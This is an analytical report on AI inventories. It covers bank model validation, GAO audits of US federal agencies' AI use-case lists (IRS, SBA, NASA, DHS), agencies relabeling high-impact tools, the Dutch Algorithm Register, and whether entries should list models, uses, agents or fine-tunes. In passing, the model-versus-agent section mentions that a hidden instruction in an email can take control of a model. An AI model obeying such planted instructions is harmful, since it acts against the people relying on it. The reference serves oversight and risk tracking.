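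Inventories work as well as they do in banks partly because banks also have validators and supervisors. Validators work separately from the people who build the models, and many can delay a launch. Supervisors visit banks and keep staff on site at the largest US ones. A supervisor who finds a serious fault can limit a model's use or make the bank hold more capital. UK supervisors can also order a review by outside experts under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. *Banking* (2023), by the accounting firm Mazars, draws on such reviews in its advice on model inventories.

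US supervisors have recently become less willing to use some of these powers. In October 2026 the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged them to drop new policies that make it harder to criticize banks formally, warning that these could obstruct oversight of AI risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. Harker (2026), a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, is more confident, arguing in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have some of the tools they need. Those tools are less useful if an examiner can't criticize a bank solely because half its models are missing from its inventory.

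The insurer with the claims agent has much weaker controls than the banks. It doesn't need a supervisor's permission to use the agent, and the data team that fine-tunes its models also judges whether they are good enough. It could adopt independent validation like the banks' without a change in the law, by having someone outside the data team test high-risk systems, with the authority to postpone a release. That person would need the chief executive's support whenever the claims department wanted to start using an agent sooner.

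## How complete and accurate are governments' inventories of their own AI?

In the United States, outside auditors can read the entries in government AI inventories, question the staff who wrote them and publish what they find, which rarely happens with a company's inventory. Dutch auditors have also compared the AI systems that government bodies run with the ones they register.

### From an executive order to 3,611 entries

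In December 2020 President Trump ordered federal agencies to list their current and planned uses of AI and to make the lists public. According to GAO (2023), the order left out research and anything classified or sensitive. It also told agencies to check their AI against a set of principles, and to fix or retire any that fell short. Congress wrote the inventory requirement into law two years later, in the Advancing American AI Act. The law requires reporting only through 2027, but OMB's instructions to agencies have no end date.

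President Biden's administration asked agencies for more detail about AI uses that could affect people's rights or safety. Trump revoked Biden's order on AI in January 2025 but kept the inventories, and in April the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) replaced the two risk labels with a single one, "high-impact". Agencies had until 2 December 2025 to publish that year's inventories, but the administration moved the deadline to 28 January 2026 after a 43-day government shutdown. By April 2026, OMB's combined list had 3,611 entries.

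The total excludes the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. Other agencies can keep an entry off the public list if publishing it would conflict with law or government-wide policy, but OMB does not accept avoiding embarrassment as a reason. An agency that uses no AI has to tell OMB and post a notice on its website, so readers can distinguish it from one that did not file, if the notice is true.

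### Did the list grow by 70% or by 105%?

Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* puts the increase in reported use cases over 2024 at 105%, while FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* puts it at nearly 70%. Both use the same 2025 entries but different totals for 2024.

US federal agencies' 2024 AI inventories were due on 16 December 2024. A day later, OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2024) had 1,757 entries from 37 agencies. It did not yet include entries from the Justice Department (240), the Transportation Department (66), the Education Department (54) and the National Credit Union Administration (16). OMB had added these by 23 January 2025, bringing the total to 2,133.

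(3,611 − 1,757) ÷ 1,757 ≈ 1.055

(3,611 − 2,133) ÷ 2,133 ≈ 0.693

The lower figure is better because the higher one counts four late lists as growth. The delay mattered even more for risky uses. In December the inventory had 227 entries that agencies had labeled as affecting rights or safety, and in January it had 351. All 124 additional entries came from the Justice Department, so the December version omitted more than a third of the uses that most needed attention.

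Earlier totals are harder to compare. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), by a Brookings fellow, puts the 2023 inventory at 710 entries, but GAO had counted far more the year before.

| Inventory | Entries | Agencies with entries |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal year 2022, large civilian agencies only | About 1,200 | 20 |
| 2023 | 710 | 21 |
| 2024, on 17 December 2024 | 1,757 | 37 |
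| 2024, on 23 January 2025 | 2,133 | 41 |
| 2025 | 3,611 | 41 |

The count of agencies' AI uses fell by 500 between 2022 and 2023, but agencies probably did not abandon that many. GAO used the agencies' own inventories, and some of these did not mark which entries could be released, so its total may include entries that were never made public. The number of agencies counted for 2025 is also uncertain, since Government Executive gives 56 and Brookings gives 41.

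### NASA's 18 and NASA's 425

NASA listed 18 uses of AI in 2024 and 425 in 2025. A spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency had not made major changes to its strategy or its actual use of AI. It had started to report research and development uses that it had previously left out.

In 2024, OMB let agencies omit research and development from their AI inventories unless the AI already influenced decisions about individuals or had an approved agreement to move into operation. Its 2025 instructions exempt basic and applied research but tell agencies to list research that aims to produce a particular AI application for their own use. An agency building software to sort a rover's photographs might therefore have to list it years before anyone relies on it.

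In fiscal year 2022, NASA and the Commerce Department had the longest AI inventories in GAO's count. By 2024 NASA had one of the shortest of any large agency, and a year later it had the second longest in the government. NASA's actual use of AI is very unlikely to have fallen and risen in the same way.

The change at NASA accounts for 407 of the 1,478 entries that the government added in 2025. Without NASA, the government-wide increase falls from 69% to 51%. The Department of Energy went from 79 entries to 340, and excluding both agencies, the increase is 40%. Energy's list also grew in 2023, which the department attributed to a clearer definition of research, and it shrank the next year. A clearer definition may also explain some of the latest rise.

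The number of entries in an inventory also doesn't measure how much people use AI. Eric Ueland, a senior OMB official, said that more than three quarters of the largest agencies had reported giving at least one major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees. An agency can report all the drafting those employees do with the chatbot as one common use, which counts the same as a project with three scientists. The total also includes systems that are retired or not yet in regular operation. About 9% of the 2025 entries were for retired systems, and nearly 60% of those with a stage listed were still in a pilot or earlier. On those figures, roughly a third of the list was in regular operation.

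Some of the growth comes from new uses of AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compared the same 11 agencies in successive years, so late or new filers don't explain why their entries rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. Changed instructions could explain part of that rise, but they are unlikely to be the only reason that entries for generative AI rose nearly ninefold, from 32 to 282. Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings analysis, told FedScoop that the 2025 increase probably came from both better reporting and new uses, and also from NASA.

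### Fifteen faulty lists out of twenty

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) compared the fiscal year 2022 AI inventories of 23 large civilian agencies with the government's instructions. Three agencies reported no AI. Of the other 20, five gave comprehensive information and 15 had gaps or errors in their inventories. Some left out required facts, such as whether a use was still in planning. Washington Technology's *Agencies have over 1,200 AI uses planned or in operation, watchdog finds* (2023) also mentions duplicates. Two agencies listed items they later decided were not AI.

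GAO's result could overstate the problem, because it counted an agency with a few blank fields as faulty, just like one whose whole list was unreliable. GAO's summary doesn't give the share of entries with errors. The result could also understate the problem, because comparing a form with its instructions won't reveal a system that nobody reported.

GAO told all 15 agencies to correct their lists. By August 2024 it had not closed any of the recommendations. The Departments of Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs had sent in newer inventories, but GAO found that these still had gaps. The Transportation Department had compiled its latest list using an earlier year's instructions. The Treasury was waiting for OMB to finish the next set of instructions.

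### Inside the tax agency

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) is the most thorough audit of a single AI inventory, that of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency. Auditors tested whether required fields were complete and dates were consistent, compared some entries with technical documents, and interviewed officials about tools that seemed to be missing.

In June 2025 the IRS had 126 active AI uses on its internal list, and 62 of the entries had at least one quality problem. More than a quarter did not state how the AI was supposed to benefit the agency. Nearly a tenth did not give the AI's status or stage of development, and at least a tenth omitted an office involved in it. GAO also thought a few entries should have been split, which the IRS disputed.

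Some of these faults are more serious than others. An overseer can question the people responsible for a tool without knowing its expected benefit, but needs to know whether the tool is running. GAO did not verify the content of every entry, so some of the other 64 may also have been wrong.

Many entries arrived late, although IRS policy requires staff to list a use as soon as managers approve resources for it. The agency's first public list, in August 2022, had 10 entries. GAO found 43 other uses that had begun by then but did not appear on the internal list until 2023 or later. If all 53 belonged on the first list, it was 19% complete:

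10 ÷ (10 + 43) ≈ 0.19

The true figure may be higher, because agencies could keep sensitive and research uses off the public list. The delays continued after 2022. The IRS, for example, began work in November 2022 on AI to identify staff who might be a threat to its systems, but did not list it until June 2025.

The delays may have led to duplicated work. Officials in the small business unit had built a tool to find possible audit issues in a tax form, and they told GAO that they might have saved the time and money if they had known sooner that another unit had a tool for the same form.

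The IRS's criminal investigators had several AI tools, supplied by contractors, that gathered information online to help build cases. None was on the agency's AI inventory in June 2025, and the investigators later said they planned to submit seven uses. The IRS had also left out the AI that a contractor, ID.me, used to verify taxpayers' identities, including biometric technology. It started adding entries for this after an earlier GAO report. Seven missing uses would be about 5% of the total, but that is a minimum because the IRS had not checked thousands of contract documents for AI.

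In 2024 the IRS introduced a quality review of each entry in its AI inventory. It suspended these reviews in early 2025 after losing staff from the team that ran them. In May officials said they were accepting entries with little more than a name, a contact and an office, since they preferred a partial entry to none. That is sensible if the missing details are added later, because a partial entry at least gives an overseer someone to call about the tool. If they are never added, nobody can judge the tool's risk from the list.

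The IRS accepted all of GAO's recommendations, including one for a full quality check of entries. Its February 2026 policy explains how the rules apply to contractors' AI and to sensitive law enforcement tools.

### The agency that had nothing to report

The Small Business Administration (SBA), which backs loans to small companies, did not publish an inventory until March 2026. When GAO (2026) asked why, the SBA gave a different reason for each period.

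The SBA adopted a machine-learning tool in 2021 to prevent fraud in pandemic loan programs, but officials believed the agency had no AI it needed to report for 2021 to 2023. Staff had asked about AI only within the office of the chief information officer. Checking completed forms would not have found the mistake. The SBA was probably one of the three agencies that reported no AI in GAO's 2023 review.

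In 2024 the agency compiled an internal list of 21 AI uses and promised on its website to release an inventory by December, but it never released one. Officials could not explain why, or say whether OMB had received the list, because the staff responsible had left without documenting their decisions.

The SBA paused all its AI in March 2025. It published its first inventory on 12 March 2026, six weeks after the deadline. It listed seven uses, all in early development.

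In September 2026 the SBA's inspector general reported that the agency's AI inventory omitted a pilot to detect fraud in pandemic loans (Bracken 2026, *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*). The inspector general considered the pilot high-impact, but SBA managers disagreed. The agency had signed a $300,000 deal with the data company Palantir for a fraud prevention pilot in January 2026. If this is the same pilot, it may have begun too late for an inventory of 2025 uses, although OMB encourages agencies to keep their public inventories up to date. The SBA agreed to create a process for collecting AI uses from every office.

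### The Dutch register

The Netherlands has a public registry of government algorithms, the Algorithm Register. In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 central government organizations about their AI. They reported 433 systems that they were using or had used, and 5% of these were in the register.

Many of the others did not have to be there. Registration was not yet a legal duty, and the government wanted organizations to begin with the systems that mattered most to the public. Of the 433 systems, 167 were still experiments and the organizations had already stopped using 141. That leaves about 125 in use. About two thirds of all the systems mainly served internal processes, such as turning speech into text, and had no direct effect on citizens or businesses. If the same was true of the 125, about 42 affected the public directly. Even if all 22 registered systems were among those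 42, the register would have held only about half of them:

22 ÷ 42 ≈ 0.52

That is the most favorable reading, because the register covered less if the registered systems included experiments or internal tools. The figure of 433 is also self-reported, and organizations could not have told the auditors about systems they had lost track of.

Leaving low-risk systems out of a register works only if organizations know which systems are risky. The Dutch organizations had not weighed risks against benefits for more than half their systems. The auditors concluded that organizations had an incentive to classify systems as low-risk, because the EU's AI Act sets extra conditions for high-risk ones.

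A year later the register still had large gaps. In August 2025 the Dutch cabinet acknowledged that registration had not progressed enough and that high-risk uses therefore lacked adequate oversight, according to PONT Data&Privacy's *Room letter with cabinet response to report AI and Algorithm Risks Netherlands* (2025).

### Why entries are missing or wrong

Agencies first have to decide what counts as AI, and federal definitions differ. GAO's 2023 report quotes six. One, from a 2018 defense law, includes systems that can learn from experience and improve when they receive data. Another, from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set, which could include fairly simple forecasting software. OMB uses the defense law's definition, but its instructions to agencies have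 changed. In 2023 agencies had to list every model that used regression, a standard statistical method for estimating one quantity from others, however simple the model was. In 2024 they no longer had to, so a model could drop off the inventory without having changed. Brookings found that some agencies had listed the statistical programming languages R and Stata as uses of AI, while others had not.

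Inventories can omit contractors' AI because agency staff may not know about it. About 80% of the entries in the IRS inventory involved a contract in some way, yet officials responsible for the ID.me contract said they had been unaware that the company used AI. Procurement staff explained that contracts describe the result the agency wants and may not mention the technology used to achieve it. The insurer whose recruitment software gained AI features in an update has the same problem. OMB now tells agencies to require vendors to disclose AI where appropriate, but in May 2025 the IRS had no process for identifying AI in new contracts.

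Secrecy keeps far more AI uses off public inventories than off internal ones. In December 2024 the IRS listed 107 uses on its internal inventory and 49 on its public one. Some secrecy is justified, since describing how the agency picks tax returns for audit could help people cheat. But the tools used by the agency's criminal investigators were also missing from the internal inventory. The investigators told GAO that OMB's 2024 instructions were unclear about commercial tools, and that they might have left some out to avoid revealing information to people outside law enforcement. GAO suggested listing such tools briefly on the main inventory and in detail on a separate, restricted one.

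Someone reading a public inventory can't tell whether an agency withheld a tool or forgot to list it. OMB does require agencies to publish the number of withheld uses that have waivers, which excuse a high-impact use from one or more of the minimum controls. The 2025 instructions don't require a count of all withheld entries, although agencies tell OMB which entries they are withholding.

Staff shortages reduce accuracy the most. The IRS research unit lost 63 people who had worked at least partly on AI, and the SBA lost the people who knew what had happened to its list. At both agencies, as at the Dutch tax service, the lists depended on a few people, and upkeep stopped when they left or had other work.

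Rule changes have affected the most entries, as NASA's list shows, and they also make it hard to follow a system from year to year. OMB asks agencies to give each use a permanent identifier, but some don't, and the combined lists for 2023 and 2024 left the identifiers out. A renamed tool can therefore look like one retirement and one new use. Brookings had to match entries by agency and name, and could pair just over 1,000 between 2024 and 2025, about half of the 2024 list. Some of the rest had ended, and others may only have been renamed.

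Auditors have named only a few missing tools, but these include tools for biometric identity checks, criminal investigations and fraud detection, where a mistake could cost someone a refund or a loan, or help start a prosecution. These examples don't show that agencies tend to omit their riskiest AI, because auditors look hardest at the tools that could do the most harm. They are more likely to notice when one of those is missing than when an agency forgets a translation program. Finding out whether high-risk or low-risk tools go missing more often would take a search of all of an agency's contracts and computers.

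## Did listing government AI systems lead to stronger controls?

US federal agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply minimum controls to their high-impact AI or stop using it. Their public inventories have fields for these controls, so outsiders could compare the entries from before and after the deadline. Some agencies filled in the fields, and a few retired tools. Others removed the high-impact label from a tool, which ended their duty to apply the minimum controls to it.

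### The rule and the ways out

The deadline comes from OMB's memorandum *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21, 2025). Under it, AI is high-impact if its output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action that significantly affects such things as people's rights, health, safety, or access to jobs and government services. OMB lists 15 kinds of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects, screening applicants for federal jobs and detecting fraud in government services.

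If an agency uses AI to flag suspicious loan applications and staff reject every flagged one, the flag is clearly a principal basis for the rejections. If an investigator instead reads each flagged file and decides from its contents, the agency can argue that the flag is not a principal basis, though the flags still determine whose files the investigator opens. Under the memorandum, AI can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision.

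An agency that uses high-impact AI must test it before deployment, assess its likely effects, monitor it and train its operators. It must also provide suitable human oversight, let people appeal against decisions where appropriate, and take feedback from users and the public. An agency that hasn't done all this for a tool has four ways to stay within the rules:

- Stop using the tool.
- Waive a control. The agency's chief AI officer must find in writing that the control would increase risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations", tell OMB within 30 days, and renew the waiver every year.
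- Run the tool as a pilot. It must be limited in scale and duration, and the chief AI officer must certify it. The agency should still apply the controls where practicable.
- Decide that the tool isn't high-impact. If it is on OMB's presumed list, an official must explain the decision in writing to the chief AI officer.

The agency's own officials make all four decisions, and three of them allow people to go on using the tool.

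### Labels and controls before the deadline

The combined inventory for 2025 had 445 high-impact uses, 215 of them at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), according to Government Executive. In another 110 cases, agencies recognized that a use was on the presumed list but decided that it wasn't high-impact, FedScoop reports. They had therefore cleared about one in five of the uses that they either labeled or presumed to be high-impact:

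110 ÷ (445 + 110) ≈ 0.20

High-impact uses made up 12.3% of the 2025 inventory, while uses affecting rights or safety made up 16.5% the year before. NASA's new research entries account for part of the drop. Without NASA, which had only one high-impact use, the 2025 share is 13.9%.

Brookings matched 207 uses that agencies had flagged in 2024 to their 2025 entries. Agencies still flagged 175 of them in 2025 but dropped the other 32 (about 15%), including nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. Of roughly 800 matched uses that agencies had not flagged in 2024, they flagged only eight (1%) in 2025. Agencies may have wanted to avoid work, but the test had also changed. In 2024 they had to flag uses that would "control or significantly influence" outcomes, which is broader than the 2025 test of whether a use is a principal basis for them. Agencies gave the new criterion as the reason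 for dropping more than half of the 32.

Brookings found that more than 85% of the deployed uses that kept the high-impact label lacked some of the required information, counting controls that agencies described as still in progress. The FBI had nine high-impact uses, all in law enforcement, and FedScoop reported that they were already deployed. None had a completed impact assessment, according to MeriTalk, a trade publication. This didn't break the rule, because agencies could keep using tools without completed assessments until the deadline. But agencies had known about similar requirements since March 2024, when President Biden's budget office issued its own version with a deadline that December. Biometric Update reported that agencies could ask to extend the December deadline.

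### What changed in April

FedScoop reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done and compared the answers with the inventories (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*).

| Agency | What it changed | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the control fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses; retired four or moved them back to pre-deployment | No gaps reported |
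| Labor | Documented controls for its one high-impact use, which removes personal details; said it had paused or stopped any that fell short | No gaps reported |
| NASA | Said it had removed uses that fell short, and kept one high-impact use | Monitoring rules and an independent review |
| State | Retired one high-impact pilot and partly documented two other uses | Information about appeals |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Took the label off a records management system | Some controls for its one deployed high-impact use |
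| Energy | Took the label off both of its deployed high-impact uses | No deployed high-impact uses left to control |
| Justice, Homeland Security, Health and Human Services, Commerce, Transportation | Posted no update | Any public evidence of compliance |

The inventories helped reporters check what officials told them. A NASA spokesperson said the agency's high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but its inventory entry showed two of them were unfinished. The State Department said it had not decommissioned any AI use, but its new inventory listed a former pilot as retired.

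The VA's result is the best evidence that the rule worked, since its 90 uses included tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. But an agency can complete seven of the nine control fields by choosing an answer from a list, so an entry can show that the VA tested a tool without showing what the test found. Some of the controls the VA listed in April may also be older than the deadline. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that the VA had described its safeguards in more detail in 2024 than in its first 2025 inventory.

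The changes at Energy probably corrected a mistaken label, though they can look like evasion. The tools were Microsoft's Copilot assistant for office software and Copilot Studio, both at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. A general office assistant is unlikely to be the principal basis for a decision about someone's rights, and OMB lets agencies report drafting and summarizing as common uses. The deadline may have prompted someone to examine the label properly for the first time.

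Agencies hardly used waivers. The only active one that FedScoop described was for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, and it wasn't needed because the Energy Department had labeled the tool as not high-impact. An agency that waives a control has to admit that a risky tool lacks it and justify the waiver again each year, but it can relabel the tool or call it a pilot without admitting this.

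### Homeland Security's revision in July

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had more than 50 high-impact AI uses when it updated its inventory in July, three months late. It had been working at reduced capacity during a partial government shutdown that passed its fiftieth day in April. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that DHS had filled in most of the missing control fields but had also changed the status of several tools.

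Customs and Border Protection removed the high-impact label from a tool travelers use to verify their identity on a mobile device. It gave no reason, although OMB requires agencies to publish one where the law allows, and it deleted the description of the controls. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, called this possibly the most troubling entry, because the agency "had previously done the work". DHS did explain why it relabeled a database officers use to screen visa applicants, saying the tool was an advanced search function and not a principal basis for any decision.

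Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved a tool that captures and analyzes license plates back to the pilot stage, although DHS had said it became operational in September 2025. ICE also deleted the tool's control fields, all of which had read "in-progress". OMB requires agencies to complete those fields only for uses that are both deployed and high-impact, so DHS may simply have been following OMB's instructions. The inventory entry doesn't show whether ICE officers now use the tool less, and the move may have ended the requirement to report controls without reducing use.

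ICE retired two high-impact tools. The Hurricane Score, in use since February 2019, rated from one to five how likely people living in the community during their immigration cases were to abscond. The other tool had screened résumés since January 2026. ICE did not publicly explain either retirement. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings guessed that the Hurricane Score had not helped ICE as intended. The timing suggests that the deadline may have mattered too, since ICE could avoid the work of documenting tests and an appeals process for the seven-year-old model by dropping it.

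Other changes made the inventory more accurate. The Transportation Security Administration added the high-impact label to a screening tool called Answer Engine, though it said an appeals process did not apply. Bowman disagreed, because an error could stop someone from traveling. ICE disclosed that it had been using a translation tool in immigration interviews since June 2025. The January inventory had listed that tool as not yet deployed, so anyone relying on it would have thought there was nothing to check.

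### When does human review remove the label?

Offices have interpreted the "principal basis" test for high-impact AI differently. Brookings found that in the first 2025 inventory, ICE classified uses as not high-impact when their output was not the principal basis for a decision, while Customs and Border Protection kept the high-impact label on uses that it said were not the sole basis. Two Justice Department offices listed what appears to be the same tool for predicting whether prisoners will reoffend, but only one called it high-impact.

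The Department of Health and Human Services labeled two of its 447 AI uses high-impact, and it had deployed neither, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact’*. It had flagged four uses in 2024, and none of them kept a label. One is a Palantir system that extracts information about the parents of children whom border officials separated from their families. The department said the tool only pulls key facts out of notices, so its output isn't a principal basis for a decision. Another had helped staff decide which reports about the safety of released children to read first. A very similar entry for 2025 mentions extracting data but not setting priorities. The department may have dropped the riskier function, or it may have only stopped describing it.

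In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, published *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026), which gives its own interpretation of which uses are high-impact. OPM considers several common uses "generally not high-impact", including résumé screening, although screening job applicants is on OMB's list of uses presumed to be high-impact. In OPM's view, if an official independently reviews the evidence and reaches a conclusion, that review, rather than the AI's output, justifies the decision. If the official approves the output without such a review, the use is high-impact. OPM also supplied fill-in-the-blank wording for agencies that want to document either conclusion.

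The distinction is sensible but hard to apply to a busy office. Suppose 300 people apply for a job and an official needs ten minutes to read each application. Reading them all takes 50 hours, and the AI saves only the time spent looking for the relevant lines. If the official reads only the 30 that the AI ranks highest, the other 270 applicants lose their chance without an independent review, and the use is probably high-impact under OPM's test. An office that reads every application and one that reads only the top 30 could write identical inventory entries.

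Staff cuts make the second way of working more likely. In *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*, Will (2026) reports that an IT official at the Agriculture Department described human oversight of AI this way. The official's remark was not specifically about hiring, but any agency that relies on human review to avoid the label needs staff to do that review.

OPM argues that agencies had applied the label too widely. In *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, Starr, OPM's chief information officer, argues that agencies were "overly cautious" and that their caution does harm, because federal hiring takes 87 days on average and applicants take other jobs while they wait. Starr does not say how many uses agencies mislabeled. OPM also supplies AI features in the hiring software that agencies use, so it benefits if they adopt such tools freely. In FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts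 to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology welcomed the clearer instructions but objected that a tool can assess candidates and make recommendations about them, which will probably weigh heavily in hiring decisions, and still escape the controls.

### Did the deadline produce controls or new labels?

The deadline almost certainly caused much of the new documentation. Most entries for deployed high-impact uses had gaps before April, and the VA and Labor then filled theirs. The deadline probably also contributed to the VA's four withdrawals and to some of the retirements elsewhere. It's less clear that publishing the inventories caused any of this, since OMB could have imposed the same deadline and collected the same forms in private.

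Publishing the inventories did more to prompt questions than to strengthen controls. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the VA was developing a program to predict which veterans might attempt suicide. FedScoop's reporters noticed the erased fields at DHS by comparing two versions of its list. But Health and Human Services did not answer their repeated questions about its labels, and DHS did not comment on its revision before FedScoop published its story. No published account shows an agency changing a control because a journalist asked about it.

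The best explanation for the relabeling of the traveler identity tool is that Customs and Border Protection wanted to escape duties, since it had already described the tool's controls and then removed both the label and the description without giving a reason. The same motive may also explain the license plate tool's return to pilot status. It explains much less of what happened at the Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Energy, where the tools look fairly harmless. It can't explain why the VA kept 215 high-impact labels, including one for a call center voice bot, or why the Transportation Security Administration added one. Agencies trying only to escape duties would have relabeled far more tools.

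However, outsiders can notice a changed label only if the use had one before. An agency that has learned how much extra work the label brings can simply never apply it. Dutch auditors saw the same incentive to classify systems as low-risk. Health and Human Services, for example, plans to have AI do a "first cut at scoring" of scholarship essays and didn't even presume that use to be high-impact. Readers can't tell from the entry whether staff will check the scores.

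An inspector general can go further than an outside reader of the inventory, who cannot question staff and would not know about unlisted tools. In April, the Small Business Administration reported no high-impact uses. Its managers had not counted the unlisted fraud pilot as high-impact, even though the model might flag loans as fraudulent, Bracken reports. The agency's inspector general, who questioned staff about the pilot, disagreed with the managers and found that the agency had no process for identifying high-impact uses.

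Nobody outside the agencies can tell how well the documented controls work. GAO found in February that the DHS inventory included the required information, but the entries contained little about how well the immigration enforcement tools performed (EconoTimes, *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain*, 2026). Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026), in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, argue that DHS and ICE have failed to meet even the administration's minimal transparency standards. It's unclear which DHS tools ran without the required controls between April and July, and whether OMB objected. There seems to be no public record of OMB ordering an agency to switch off a tool that missed the deadline.

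A revised DHS policy gives the department another way to avoid controls by letting its chief AI officer waive any of the policy's requirements, even for uses the policy prohibits, according to FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (October 2026). OMB's limits on waivers for high-impact AI still apply. They require a written assessment of the specific tool and, where the law allows, a public summary, so outsiders should be able to see if the department starts to use waivers more often.

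## Should an entry describe a model, a use, an agent or a fine-tune?

Banks list models, US agencies list uses of AI, and European firms list the ways they process personal data. An organization building an AI inventory has to choose one of these units or combine several, and that choice determines which problems a reader of the inventory can notice.

### Five models, 40 agents or 20,000 runs

Suppose the insurer has bought two base models, which are general-purpose models that suppliers sell ready-made, and has trained three fine-tunes from them. Its staff have built 40 agents, and each agent starts 500 times a day. If every model gets an entry, including the fine-tunes, the list has five entries. If every agent gets one, it has 40. If every run gets one, the list grows by 20,000 entries a day:

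40 × 500 = 20,000

The agents might serve 12 purposes between them, so a list of uses would have 12 entries.

| Unit | Entries | What a reader can see | What a reader can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2 | Flaws that many systems share; which supplier can change them | Whom the systems affect; what data they can reach |
| Fine-tune | 3 | Changed behavior, lost safeguards, the parent model | What anyone uses it for |
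| Use | 12 | The people affected; the legal duties | Which model does the work; what else the software can do |
| Agent | 40 | Permissions, tools and owner | Flaws that agents share; their combined effect on one customer |
| Run | 20,000 a day | What happened in one case | Any pattern, unless software searches the records |

If a supplier announces that a hidden instruction in an email can take control of its model, the head of IT can immediately see from a list of models that the insurer is exposed. The list doesn't show which of the 40 agents read email, or whether those agents refuse claims or only send reminders.

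Legal duties usually depend on how a system is used. The European Commission's draft guidelines from May 2026 explain which uses count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a tool that writes job descriptions from qualifications a person has chosen could be exempt, while a tool that generates the required qualifications would be high-risk. Both tools could run on the same model, so the insurer's lawyers need a list of uses. That list is much less help when a model is faulty. OMB's form for federal agencies has a field for the vendor but none for the model's name or version, so someone looking for every federal use of a particular model would have to search by vendor and then ask which model each use runs on.

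Agents with the same model and purpose can carry different risks. Two of the insurer's agents might both summarize long reports, but one might read published research while the other reads customers' medical files. The inventory would show this difference only if each agent had its own entry.

A fine-tune needs its own entry because the supplier's test results may no longer apply to it. A model that the insurer trains on old claims letters will tend to imitate past decisions, including unfair ones. Further training can also unintentionally weaken behaviors the supplier built in, such as refusing to reveal personal data. A manager who sees only the parent model's name might rely on tests of a model that the insurer no longer uses.

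Individual runs belong in a log rather than in the inventory, because reading a single day's records at one minute per run would take a person 333 hours. If every line in the log includes the agent's identifier, an investigator can trace a wrongly refused claim to the agent's inventory entry and owner.

The choice of unit also affects how staff behave. If every agent entry brings a security review, a department can merge its ten agents into one "office assistant" that holds all their permissions. This shortens the inventory but lets a single error do more damage. A firm can remove much of this temptation by setting the risk class according to the most sensitive thing an agent can reach. Merging would then subject the harmless tasks to the strictest review.

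### One entry or three?

GAO and the IRS disagreed about this question during GAO's audit of the IRS's inventory. The IRS had built a system to help select tax returns for research audits. Two other business units later began using it to choose returns to audit for suspected noncompliance. The IRS listed all three applications in one entry, arguing that they had a similar goal.

GAO thought each application should have its own entry. The IRS could then record when the system went into operation in each unit, which risks were specific to each application and whether that application met the federal definition of high-impact. GAO also cited its AI accountability framework, which advises agencies to assess whether expanding a system beyond its original context is appropriate.

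The second disagreement was about two tools for programmers, one that translated old code into a modern language and a chatbot that answered questions about the code. The staff responsible confirmed that the tools operated independently, but the IRS's AI governance team considered them part of the same "use case scenario". The IRS defines a use case as the application of an AI technique to a particular business need, and allows one use case to contain several models. GAO replied that the definition also describes a specific use of a technology, and that an agency should separately evaluate parts of a system that do clearly different things.

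GAO has the better argument about the audit system. Its mistakes could harm taxpayers in three programs, and one entry can't give three start dates or three risk classes. The programming tools matter less, because an error in either would first reach an IRS programmer, who could catch it. But the IRS has a reasonable case for shorter lists, since three entries for one system would repeat the same description of its design and data, and staff might update only one of them.

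But the IRS didn't apply one rule consistently. It had at least six entries for tools that extract data from paper tax forms, which five business units had bought from different vendors, yet it had only one entry for a system with three applications and one for two systems that shared a broad purpose. The IRS's instructions to staff didn't explain when to fill out more than one entry, and its quality checklist didn't cover whether each entry described a single use, so the teams that submitted the forms probably decided for themselves.

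Staff should split an entry whenever one of its important fields needs more than one answer, which would settle most such cases. The audit system would get three entries because it affects three groups of taxpayers. If the insurer's recruitment and claims departments shared an agent, each would also need its own entry.

### Twenty uses that agencies may report together

OMB also lets federal agencies combine entries for 20 common uses, unless a use is high-impact. OMB considered it impracticable to collect a separate report for every instance of AI in ordinary commercial software. The law doesn't let agencies leave these uses out entirely, so they certify each year that the uses exist.

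Most of the 20 items are routine office work, but the list also includes generating code and managing security controls for information systems, where an AI with broad permissions could do more harm than one that plans travel.

Collective reporting suits a public list, but inside an organization it can hide differences that matter for oversight. If 25 of the insurer's 40 agents sort email, summarize reports or write first drafts, three collective entries would cut the list from 40 entries to 18. But the agent that summarizes medical files would share an entry with the one that summarizes published research. The insurer could avoid this by grouping only agents that read no personal data and can't send or change anything.

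### Tracing a fine-tune to its parent

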